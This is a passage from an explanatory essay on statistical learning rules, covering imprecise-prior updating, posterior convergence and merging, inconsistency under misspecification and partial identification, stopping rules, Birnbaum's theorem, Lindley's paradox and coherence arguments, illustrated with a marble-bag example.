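These rules use the data twice, once to select priors and again to update them, so they can make a person too confident after a small sample. After the first blue marble, maximum-likelihood updating gives red a probability of 0, whether the person starts from Walley's set or from every possible prior. Carnap criticised the straight rule for producing the same kind of certainty.

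Dropping priors can even make cautious people prefer the bet they know less about, as Heyen (2014) shows for Epstein and Schneider's framework. Suppose a fair lottery chose the share of blue marbles in one bag, with every share equally likely, and nobody knows how a second bag was filled. One marble is drawn from each bag, and both are blue. The next marble from the first bag has a 2/3 probability of being blue. For the second bag, a person who starts from every possible prior and sets c at 0.8 finds that the lowest probability of blue is 0.8. They would therefore rather bet on blue from the second bag, although the rule is meant to describe people who avoid unknown odds. Heyen offers two modifications that avoid this.

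Vallinder raises two problems for a rule that drops any prior whose likelihood is below a fixed threshold. The rule might leave no priors, and the final set can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. A threshold relative to the best prior always leaves at least one, but order still matters if dropped priors can't return. Suppose someone starts with Walley's set with s = 2 and draws six marbles, one of them red. After each draw, they permanently drop every prior whose likelihood on the whole sample so far is less than half that of the best prior (c = 0.5). If the red marble comes first, only priors with t of at least 0.5 survive that draw, so after six draws the probability of red is at least 0.25. If it comes last, the five earlier draws eliminate every t above 0.22, and the final probability is at most about 0.18.

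Epstein and Schneider avoid this by retesting the whole original set of priors after every draw, so a discarded prior can return. In the actual sequence, a prior with t = 0.6 fails the test after the first blue marble but passes it after the sixth draw.

Choosing c remains difficult. The link to conventional tests applies to point-mass priors and large samples, so it gives little guidance to someone with six marbles and Walley's set. Limiting s or setting a threshold can overcome inertia, but both require choosing a number that the data don't determine.

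### Keeping to an earlier plan

Dropping priors can also lead people to abandon their own plans. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of a claim is between 0.3 and 0.7. A test gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After a positive result, updating every prior gives a range from 0.63 to 0.90. The person can then take 0.3 for certain, or a bet that wins 1 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. At the lowest probability, 0.63, the bet has an expected value of 0.26, so the person plans to take the certain 0.3. But if they replace that range with 0.7 to 0.9 after seeing the result, the bet has an expected value of at least 0.4, and they take it.

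A likelihood threshold can cause the same reversal. With c at 0.7, a positive result eliminates every prior below 0.39. The lowest posterior is then 0.72, so the bet is worth 0.44.

Keeping every prior doesn't guarantee consistency either, as the ticket on the coin showed. According to Cheng, maximum-likelihood updating agrees with earlier preferences when the bet would have paid a large enough prize if the observed event hadn't happened. A cautious person judges such a bet by the priors that make the prize least likely, and these are the priors that make the observed event most likely. Pires explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler considered the rule pessimistic because it reflects disappointment that the event occurred. Updating every prior, by Cheng's account, agrees with earlier preferences when the bet would have paid exactly as much without the event as it is worth after the event.

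Researchers have recently looked for updating rules that preserve more of the earlier plan. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (2025 version), a person starts with one benchmark prior and a set of others they consider plausible. When data arrive, they replace the benchmark with the plausible prior that has the highest likelihood and update that one. Someone who starts with the uniform prior and considers all of Walley's set with s = 2 plausible would switch to the prior with t = 0.28 after the six draws, and give red a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.25. The rule is designed to keep behaviour as consistent over time as possible. It can also reproduce many common biases in probabilistic reasoning, which makes it promising as a description of how people reason but is hardly a reason to adopt it.

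*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) keeps prior-by-prior updating but changes the initial set of beliefs. It considers people who, after updating every prior, choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Their choices become consistent over time if we evaluate their original plans with a larger set of joint beliefs about the unknown and the data. The paper also examines when using the larger set doesn't change how they rank actions that ignore the data.

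*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) starts from plans chosen before any data arrive to minimise the worst-case expected loss. To stick to such a plan, a person has to act as if they had updated a single prior, called the "least favourable" one. That prior depends on the decision and the options, so after seeing the same six marbles, a person could act on one belief when betting on the next draw and another when estimating the share of red. Updating this way is therefore not a single learning rule in Liang's sense.

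## Does more data bring the beliefs together?

After six marbles, the choice of learning rule greatly affects the resulting belief. Suppose the draws continue to 600 and 100 of the marbles are red, so the observed frequency is still one in six. The table shows how much closer together the beliefs from the main rules are now.

| | After 6 draws (1 red) | After 600 draws (100 red) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood estimate | 0.167 | 0.167 |
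| Probability that the next marble is red, uniform prior | 0.250 | 0.168 |
| The same probability, imprecise Dirichlet model (s = 2) | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.166 to 0.169 |
| 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.004 to 0.64 | 0.138 to 0.199 |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.04 to 0.58 | 0.139 to 0.199 |

For problems as simple as the bag, theorems guarantee this kind of agreement. In more complicated problems, people can disagree permanently, or agree on something false, even with unlimited data.

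### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The theorem describes the shape of a posterior in a large sample. Let θ₀ be the true value, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate from n observations, and i(θ₀) the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood of a single observation curves, on average, at the true value. The posterior then approaches a normal curve with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n i(θ₀)). In symbols,

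max over B of | P(θ in B | data) − N(B) | → 0,

where B is any set of values and N(B) is the probability that this normal curve gives to B. For the bag, i(θ) is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the variance is about θ(1 − θ)/n. With 100 reds in 600 draws, the normal curve has a standard deviation of 0.015 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.137 and 0.196.

The normal curve appears because the log-likelihood is a sum of n terms, one for each observation. Near its peak, this sum looks like a downward parabola that gets steeper as n grows, and the exponential of such a parabola is a normal curve. Once n is large enough, the values with non-negligible likelihood lie in a range so narrow that the prior is nearly flat across it, and multiplying by the prior makes almost no difference.

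Credible and confidence intervals nearly coincide because, over repeated samples, θ̂ varies around θ₀ with the same variance as the posterior, 1/(n i(θ₀)). An interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of θ̂ therefore holds about 95% of the posterior probability and contains θ₀ in about 95% of samples.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) set out the conditions in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. The model must be correct and smooth, with a finite number of unknowns, and different values of the unknowns must produce different distributions of data. The prior must have a continuous, positive density around the true value, which must not lie at the edge of the possible range. If the bag holds no red marbles, the posterior from a uniform prior concentrates near zero but never becomes approximately normal. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*,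 Brunel (2026) replaces the technical smoothness conditions with the simpler requirement that the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior both be concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. The bag with a uniform prior meets this requirement.

A point-mass belief never approaches the normal curve, however large the sample. After 600 draws, it leads to nearly the same bets as a continuous posterior on the next marble, but to different bets on how close the share is to 1/6.

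The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. For any sample size, some prior is strong enough to outweigh the data. This causes belief inertia, which matters to an analyst who allows a whole class of rules at once.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions, which doesn't require independent observations or a fixed unknown such as θ. Suppose two people hold beliefs P and Q about an endless sequence of observations. They must agree on what is possible, so that every event with probability zero under P has probability zero under Q, and the reverse. Mathematicians call this mutual absolute continuity. As Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain, the two people's predictions then merge with probability 1. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event,

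max over E of | P(E | data so far) − Q(E | data so far) |,

shrinks to zero.

This condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one person has a uniform prior over the share of red marbles, and another gives probability 1/10 to "exactly half are red" and spreads the rest evenly. If exactly half are red, the second person will become almost certain of it, while the first will always give it probability zero. They will never agree on whether the long-run frequency is exactly 1/2, although their predictions for the next hundred marbles will converge. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging in Blackwell and Dubins' strong sense.

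For most purposes, a weaker kind of merging that ignores infinitely fine distinctions is enough. Diaconis and Freedman show that, under some technical conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when people with any other prior are sure that their predictions will merge with its predictions in this weaker sense. Consistency should therefore interest even Bayesians who reject the idea of a true θ and care only about whether people will come to agree.

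Blackwell and Dubins' guarantee is also limited because, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out, the theorem on its Bayesian interpretation concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. Two people who are both certain that nobody will swap the bag can be certain that their predictions will merge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictions will merge if someone does swap it.

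A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in the 1940s has the same limitation. Under very general conditions, Bayesians can be certain that their posterior will concentrate on the truth, because the possible truths for which it fails to do so have a total prior probability of zero. There are no such exceptions with a uniform prior for the bag, but with infinitely many unknowns they can include almost every possible truth.

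### Infinitely many unknowns

Diaconis and Freedman imagine a die with infinitely many sides, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an unknown probability. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for this die that leads to the wrong distribution even as the data grow without limit. The true distribution is geometric, which means that each number's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, and its parameter is 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but as the rolls accumulate, the posterior settles on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

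A distribution counts as being in a neighbourhood of the truth if it nearly matches the true probabilities on some finite list of numbers, even if it is badly wrong about the large numbers beyond the list. Those large numbers keep turning up in a long sample, and each one can sharply lower the distribution's likelihood. A prior can therefore include many distributions that are in the neighbourhood but fit the data worse than one outside it.

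Freedman proved in 1965 that, in a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a true distribution are inconsistent. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, replies that this only shows that a condition is missing, and that Lorraine Schwartz had already found one. Her condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P₀ to another distribution P,

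K(P₀, P) = average of log[P₀(x)/P(x)] when x comes from P₀.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution P from the truth is the average amount per observation by which P's log-likelihood falls short of the truth's, so it includes errors about rare outcomes. The posterior is consistent if the prior gives positive probability to the distributions with a divergence below δ, however small δ is, and if tests can distinguish the truth from more distant distributions. The condition on the prior is not necessary. Kleijn gives an example in which observations come from an interval of length 1 whose location is unknown. No prior can satisfy the condition there, but the posterior is still consistent.

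Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake that an analyst could easily make. It involves the Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution from a few colours to any number of outcomes. The analyst starts with a guess H at the whole distribution and treats it as worth α imaginary observations. After N real observations, the estimate is

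α/(α + N) × H + N/(α + N) × observed frequencies,

which has the same form as Carnap's formula. If α is fixed, H loses its influence as N grows. Linero's analyst doesn't know how far to trust H, and so puts a prior on α as well.

This seems modest, but it can be disastrous. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts its probability on separate points, so the model predicts that some values will occur more than once. Exact measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat. Under the model, the lack of repeats is evidence that α is large, and this evidence grows with the sample. The outcome depends on how fast the prior on α falls towards zero at large values:

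- With a half-normal prior, α grows more slowly than N, and the estimate converges on the truth.
- With an exponential prior, α grows in proportion to N. If the prior has a mean of 1, H keeps a weight of about 32% however much data arrives.
- With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a much heavier tail, α grows faster than N and the analyst ends up certain of H.

Linero has seen this mistake while reviewing real work, and suggests choosing α by how well the resulting estimate predicts observations left out of the calculation. A frequentist who uses only the observed frequencies avoids the problem, because those frequencies converge on the truth.

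In Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example, each measurement is θ plus an error from an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for θ is normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process centred on a Cauchy distribution. Because no two measurements are equal, the posterior for θ can behave almost as if the errors followed that Cauchy distribution.

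Suppose the true value of θ is 0 and every error is either 2 or −2. The Cauchy likelihood is the product of 1/[1 + (x − θ)²] over all the readings x. With equal numbers of readings at 2 and −2, it peaks at θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73, with a dip at the true value. One extra reading at 2 makes 1.73 about 14 times as likely as −1.73, and one extra reading at −2 does the reverse. The belief therefore jumps between two wrong answers and never settles. Diaconis and Freedman smooth the errors into a continuous curve with three humps and get the same behaviour.

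The mean and median of the readings converge on the truth here. A frequentist who assumed Cauchy errors and used maximum likelihood would go wrong in the same way as the Bayesian, but could simply use the mean or median instead. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the Bayesian estimate is consistent if the error curve has a single hump of a suitable shape.

*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) avoids the oscillation by replacing Bayes' rule. The learner instead adopts the belief that best balances fit to the data against distance from the prior. If the measure of distance has an upper limit, enough data can outweigh any prior. A committed Bayesian, however, may not want to give up Bayes' rule to get consistency.

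Diaconis and Freedman agree that people with a precise prior should use it and ignore exceptions to which they give probability zero. But hardly anyone has a precise opinion about infinitely many quantities, so analysts usually choose a convenient prior. In such problems, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Diaconis and Freedman recommend inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each, and changing the prior if the results look unreasonable.

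Even a consistent posterior can have intervals with the wrong coverage, because the Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't hold in general when a model has infinitely many unknowns. Kleijn proves that, with a suitable prior, an analyst can enlarge credible sets so that their coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose someone believes that every bag of marbles is either half red or one-tenth red, but this bag is actually 30% red. Both models are off by 20 percentage points, but the half-red model fits better because its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.082, compared with 0.154 for the one-tenth model. If 100 draws include 30 reds, that result is about 1,260 times as probable under the half-red model as under the one-tenth model. With more draws, this person becomes increasingly certain that half the marbles are red.

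In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed more generally that when the truth is outside the model, the posterior concentrates on the values with the smallest divergence from the truth. If several values tie, the belief may never settle on one, as happens with the two factory bags when the true share is about 26.8%.

The maximum likelihood estimate converges on the same closest value, so this failure affects both schools. Because of it, people with different models can disagree permanently. In the house price example, a normal model led to the mean and a Laplace model to the median. If a few expensive houses raise the market's mean price well above its median, people using these two models will become certain of different central prices, whether they are Bayesians or frequentists.

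Intervals can go wrong even when the closest value is the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior still approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width may be wrong. For a single unknown, let V be the curvature of the divergence at its minimum and S the average squared slope of the log-likelihood there. Then

posterior variance ≈ 1/(nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated samples ≈ S/(nV²).

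If the model is correct, S equals V and the variances match. If it is wrong, they can differ by any amount.

For example, suppose the owner of a scale assumes its error has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, when it is really 3. The average of the readings still converges on the true weight, but the 95% credible interval is only a third as wide as it should be. It contains the true weight about 49% of the time, and more readings don't improve this. If the standard deviation is instead half a kilogram, the interval is too wide and contains the true weight more than 99.9% of the time.

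A standard confidence interval that assumes an error of 1 kilogram is wrong in the same way. Frequentists can correct the width with the sandwich formula, which estimates S and V separately from the data. A Bayesian can treat the size of the error as another unknown, which works here but requires knowing which assumption to relax. Neither method helps the person with the two factory bags, because the sandwich formula gives correct intervals only for the closest value in the model.

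A wrong model can also keep the posterior from concentrating in samples of practical size. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tests regression models that assume equal noise at every point, using data in which half the points are artificially easy to predict. It proposes SafeBayes, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1 when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so that each observation counts for less. In the experiments, SafeBayes predicted much better than standard Bayesian updating when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when it was right.

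### When the data only give bounds

Suppose a survey asks people whether they support a new law. Twenty per cent don't answer, and half of those who do answer say yes. If m is the share of supporters among the people who didn't answer, the share in the whole population is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × m = 0.4 + 0.2m.

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Surveying more people with the same response rate gives more precise estimates of these two limits but no information about m. Economists call the true share "partially identified" and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 its "identified set".

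A Bayesian needs a prior for m, and the answers never change it. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the true share approaches a uniform distribution between 0.4 and 0.6, and the 95% credible interval approaches 0.405 to 0.595. For a Bayesian who is sure that m lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, the interval approaches 0.481 to 0.519. More answers of this kind will never make the two agree about the true share, although both will make the same predictions about who answers next and what they say.

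A frequentist confidence interval has to cover the true share wherever it lies in the range and allow for sampling error in the limits. An interval that covers the whole range at least 95% of the time runs from about 0.37 to 0.63 with 1,000 people in the survey, and from 0.397 to 0.603 with 100,000. Credible intervals thus end up inside the identified set, while confidence intervals extend slightly beyond it. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this pattern is general in large samples.

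In large samples, the 95% credible interval from a uniform prior for m almost always contains the true share if it is 0.5, but almost always misses it if everyone who didn't answer supports the law, which makes the true share 0.6. The interval's coverage is 95% only when averaged over that prior, and no amount of data can show whether the prior was reasonable.

So the missing information limits both schools, but only a Bayesian with a single prior ends up with a precise belief within the range. A frequentist can also be too precise, by ignoring the people who didn't answer and reporting 0.5. This assumes that m is exactly 0.5, which the data can't confirm either.

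In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) reconcile the two schools by using a set of priors. They divide the prior into a part that data can revise (here, the prior on the response rate and the answers) and a part that data can't (here, the prior on m given those quantities). They keep a single prior for the first part and allow every possible prior for the second. The posterior means of the true share then range from about 0.4 to 0.6, and this range converges to the identified set. They also define a robust credible region, which has at least 95% probability under every posterior in the set. With 1,000 people, this region is almost the same as the confidence interval, and its coverage of the identified set approaches 95% in large samples.

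Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest comparing the widths of the ordinary and robust regions to measure how much of a conclusion comes from the unrevisable prior. For the person sure that m lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the ordinary interval is about 81% narrower than the robust one when the sample is very large, and that extra precision comes entirely from the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa apply their method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. All the 90% robust regions they report include an effect of zero. When the model restricts only the signs of certain effects, the standard Bayesian results depend largely on the unrevisable prior.

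A Bayesian who uses a single prior can also avoid the conflict by estimating the range instead of the true share, because the data do determine where the range begins and ends. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) finds that a credible set for the whole range has the correct coverage in large samples, while one for the true value is still too small. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) lists several other Bayesian methods that take this approach. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) develops a Bayesian counterpart to frequentist methods that find the identified set by measuring how well each possible value satisfies the model's restrictions.

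### When people are unsure what the evidence means

A similar gap in the data can keep people's beliefs apart when they are unsure how reliable their evidence is. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study two people who see the same endless series of signals about some fact. If both know how often the signals are right, they eventually learn the fact and agree. Even a little doubt about the signals' reliability can prevent this.

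Suppose Ann and Ben read the same reports on whether a drug works. Each report is favourable or unfavourable. Ann starts with a probability of 1/3 that the drug works, and Ben with 2/3. Ann is 99% sure the reports are right between 68% and 72% of the time, and Ben is 99% sure they are right between 73% and 77% of the time. Both leave a 1% chance that the accuracy is anywhere from 0 to 100%.

In the long run, 70% of the reports are favourable. Ann expected this if the drug works, so her probability that it works rises to 0.999. Ben expected about 75% favourable reports if the drug works and 25% if it doesn't. He takes 70% as a sign that he was wrong about the reports. He considers that result equally probable whether or not the drug works, so he stays at 2/3. If 75% of the reports had been favourable, Ben would have become almost certain that the drug works and Ann would have stayed at 1/3.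 At most other frequencies, neither would have changed their mind. The gap between their probabilities is always at least about a third. Before reading any reports, each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because Ann and Ben come to agree about future reports. After the long run, both expect 70% of them to be favourable. They disagree about what this frequency means, and no further report can settle that.

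Ben would find 75% favourable reports more convincing than 90%, and Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning with an example. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A few papers in that journal make a candidate look strong, but 2,000 would make the president doubt the journal. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that agreement can break down even when more favourable signals always make both people more confident.

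A frequentist who assumes nothing about the reports' accuracy can't learn whether the drug works either, because any frequency of favourable reports is possible whether it works or not. A confidence set would include both possibilities however many reports came in. The frequentist could learn the answer by assuming that the reports are right more than half the time, because a majority of favourable reports would then mean that the drug works. Ann and Ben would also come to agree if both were certain of that assumption. Their disagreement depends on the small probability they give to the reports being wrong more often than right.

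Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any standard model with known reliability, some form of vanishingly small doubt about that reliability produces lasting disagreement, though not every small doubt does. In their main example, agreement is fragile if the probability of a surprising level of reliability falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. It is hard to know which is more realistic, because that depends on how people think about frequencies they hardly ever expect to see.

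The disagreement may also take a long time to appear. When there is little doubt about how reliable the signals are, the first ones have much the same effect as they would if everyone knew their reliability, so beliefs move closer together. They can stay close until the sample is large enough for the exact frequency to matter, and then move apart.

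## On what grounds can one learning rule be preferred to another?

People who use different learning rules won't always come to agree as they get more data, and most decisions have to be made before a large sample is available, so anyone choosing a rule needs some other reason to prefer it. Statisticians and philosophers have appealed to principles of evidence, the coherence of bets, error rates and the quality of decisions. These standards often favour different rules, for example when an experimenter stops collecting data at a convenient moment or tests whether a quantity has one exact value.

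### Should the plan for stopping matter?

In Walley's six-marble example, the p-value for a half-red bag was 0.109 if the plan was to draw exactly six marbles and 0.031 if the plan was to stop at the first red one. They differ because a p-value adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the actual one, and the possible results depend on the plan. By the usual 5% standard, only the second p-value counts against a half-red bag.

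A fixed prior gives the same posterior under both plans. The probability of one red marble in six draws is 6θ(1 − θ)⁵ if the plan was to draw six times, and θ(1 − θ)⁵ if the plan was to draw until the first red marble. The factor of 6 cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior.

According to the likelihood principle, results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should lead to the same conclusion under any given method. P-values and confidence intervals violate it because they depend on results that could have occurred but didn't.

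### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that even frequentists have to accept the likelihood principle, because it follows from two principles that many of them already hold. According to the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the conclusion should depend only on the experiment actually run. According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment should lead to the same conclusion if the difference between them carries no information about the unknown.

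Suppose a fair coin decides between the two plans for the marbles. By conditionality, a result from either plan means the same whether a coin or a person chose the plan. The toss and the draws can also be treated as a single experiment. In that experiment, the probability of using the first plan and drawing one red in six is 3θ(1 − θ)⁵, and the probability of using the second and drawing the first red on the sixth draw is ½θ(1 − θ)⁵. The first result is six times as probable as the second whatever θ is, so if we know that one of them occurred, finding out which one tells us nothing about θ. By sufficiency, both results should then lead to the same conclusion about θ, and by conditionality this should also hold without the coin.

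Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, replies that these steps require incompatible calculations. A frequentist who treats the toss as part of the experiment averages the two p-values and reports 0.070 for both results, which satisfies sufficiency. Conditionality forbids this averaging, so the frequentist must report 0.109 or 0.031, depending on the plan. Mayo argues that a person can accept sufficiency and conditionality but still reject the likelihood principle, because nobody can apply both calculations to the same data.

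Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, answer that Mayo's sufficiency principle differs from Birnbaum's. Hers applies to the number a method produces from the combined experiment, while his applies to the conclusion a person finally draws. By Birnbaum's definition, someone who reports 0.109 for one result and 0.031 for the other violates sufficiency, and the proof works.

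Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, traces the problem with the theorem to a known flaw in a broader form of conditionality, which covers any feature of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown. Some experiments have several such features, and a frequentist's error rates depend on which one they use. In an example of Evans's that Peña and Berger discuss, when the unknown is 1, the chance of estimating it correctly is 1/2 by one calculation and 1/3 by another. Evans considers the theorem almost vacuous because it requires people to treat such cases as equivalent.

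In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) checked the theorem for finite models with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Any method that satisfies the broader form of conditionality also satisfies the likelihood principle, and sufficiency need not be assumed separately. That leaves open whether conditionality should be an equality. A frequentist can agree to ignore the experiment that the coin didn't select, yet deny that results from differently planned experiments are equivalent. Birnbaum later blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation" for what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom". According to Mayo, he ended up accepting the likelihood principle only for comparisons between two single values chosen in advance.

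### Sampling until the result looks good

Frequentists also object to what the likelihood principle permits. Suppose the true mean is zero, and someone takes readings with a normal error of known size, checking after each one whether the average so far differs from zero at the 5% level. The chance of finding such a difference at least once is about 8% within two readings and 19% within ten. If they keep taking readings, they are certain to find one eventually.

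In Mayo's example, the experimenter first gets a significant result at the 169th reading. The likelihood is the same as if they had planned 169 readings from the start, so under the likelihood principle it doesn't matter how they decided to stop. Cox thought this example was enough to refute the principle. Frequentists do run trials that can stop early. Mayo (2025) explains in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* that they count the probability of a significant result at any of the checks.

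Whether this experimenter can also mislead a Bayesian depends on the prior. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the mean is the same as the usual confidence interval, so an experimenter who keeps collecting data long enough will always get one that excludes zero. But a flat prior gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero, so it doesn't suit someone who thinks zero is a serious possibility.

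A prior that gives some probability to a mean of exactly zero limits how often the choice of when to stop can produce misleading evidence. Bayesians compare two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, which is the average likelihood under one divided by the average likelihood under the other. If the true mean is zero, and the prior under the alternative is proper, the probability that the Bayes factor ever favours the alternative by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1/20, however the experimenter decides when to stop. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves guarantees of this kind. The guarantees are weaker when the tested hypothesis allows many values, because they then hold only on average over that hypothesis's prior.

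Lindley (1957) explains in *A Statistical Paradox* that an experimenter who waits for a significant result will usually get it quickly if there is a real effect, and only after many readings if there isn't. The posterior depends on the number of readings, so a barely significant result in a very large sample can favour zero effect.

Bayesians sometimes have reason to ask about the stopping rule too. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) gives the example of a researcher who may have chosen the rule after a pilot experiment, in which case the choice carries information about the pilot's results. Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, argues that the rule can affect what a Bayesian should do even when it doesn't affect the posterior.

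### Lindley's paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 5,098 times in 10,000 tosses. If the coin is fair, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50. The result is therefore 1.96 standard deviations above the expected 5,000, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.05.

A Bayesian gives the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over every possible chance of heads. A fair coin produces exactly 5,098 heads with probability about 0.00117. Under the uniform alternative, every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 is equally probable, so 5,098 has probability 1/10,001. The result is about 11.7 times as probable with a fair coin, so the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 11.7/12.7, or about 0.92.

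A coin with a 50.98% chance of heads makes the result 6.8 times as probable as a fair coin does. But only coins with a chance of heads between 50% and about 52% fit the data better than a fair coin, and the uniform alternative assigns them just 2% of its probability. Most of the rest goes to coins that would almost never produce such a result.

Lindley showed that the conflict grows with the sample size. The table uses his approximation to give the posterior probability that a coin is fair when the number of heads is exactly 1.96 standard deviations from half the tosses.

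| Tosses | Probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 |
| 25,000 | 0.95 |

He concluded that a 5% significance level doesn't mean the same thing in a small sample as in a large one.

One reply is that the Bayesian's answer depends heavily on the uniform alternative. Hardly anyone who suspects a coin is biased thinks a 5% chance of heads is as likely as a 51% chance. If the alternative covers only chances between 45% and 55%, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 0.54. If it covers only 49% to 51%, the probability falls to 0.31, and no alternative can bring it below 0.13.

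The problem is worse for quantities without natural limits. Villa and Walker (2015) point out in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the probability of the exact hypothesis tends to 1 as the prior under the alternative gets wider. A very wide prior meant to express ignorance therefore favours the exact hypothesis. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express indifference to the sample size, which stops the Bayes factor from changing with it.

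A frequentist can also question the prior probability of 1/2 for "exactly fair". If the Bayesian instead uses a uniform prior over the whole range, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.975, and the conflict disappears. Lindley thought it was right to concentrate probability on a single value when that value is special, as with genes on different chromosomes, whose linkage parameter is exactly 1/2. He conceded that people may more often care only whether a hypothesis is approximately true.

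Allowing the coin to be slightly unfair doesn't by itself remove the conflict. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) explains that spreading the probability concentrated at exactly 50% over a narrow range makes little difference. If "fair" means a chance of heads between 49.9% and 50.1%, the probability that the coin is fair is still 0.92.

Frequentists can reply that the p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. With 10,000 tosses, a test can detect a very small bias, and the 95% confidence interval runs only from 50.0% to 52.0%. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) describes the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. Someone who needs a coin that is fair to within one percentage point should test that hypothesis, and 5,098 heads would give them no reason to reject it. A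 frequentist can also use a stricter threshold for larger samples, because Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't justify keeping the threshold fixed, as Lindley noted.

These replies make the paradox less troubling, but they don't refute Lindley's objection that a fixed 5% threshold for p-values represents different strengths of evidence in different samples.

### Coherence

One argument for having a prior is that a person without one may accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that they consider fair individually but that together lose them money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. For example, someone who pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the result is red, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not, has spent $1.10 to get back exactly $1. To rule out such losses, a person's betting prices must follow the laws of probability.

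A related argument supports Bayes' rule. Consider someone who is certain, after six marbles, that the share of red is 1/6, and who plans to adopt a new estimate after the seventh. For now, they think the seventh marble will tell them nothing about the eighth. A bookmaker can offer them two deals on a ticket that pays a dollar if the eighth marble is red:

- They sell the ticket for 1/6 of a dollar, but the sale counts only if the seventh marble is red. If it is, their estimate rises to 2/7 and they buy the ticket back at that price, losing about 12 cents.
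- They buy the ticket for 1/6 of a dollar, but the purchase counts only if the seventh marble isn't red. If it isn't, their estimate falls to 1/7 and they sell the ticket at that price, losing about 2 cents.

They lose money whatever the seventh marble is. Someone who updates a proper prior by Bayes' rule avoids this, because they price a conditional bet the same before and after the draw.

These arguments apply only to people who would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Neyman's statistician uses an estimate to guide action and needn't bet on it. Someone with a set of priors has separate buying and selling prices, and can avoid a sure loss without settling on one prior.

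In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument based on preferences instead of bets. His axioms require people to be able to rank any two options. They also include the sure-thing principle, which requires someone who would prefer one option whether or not the next marble is red to prefer it before seeing the marble. Savage proved that a person who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution. Lindley inferred that no statistical method should grossly contradict the existence of a prior.

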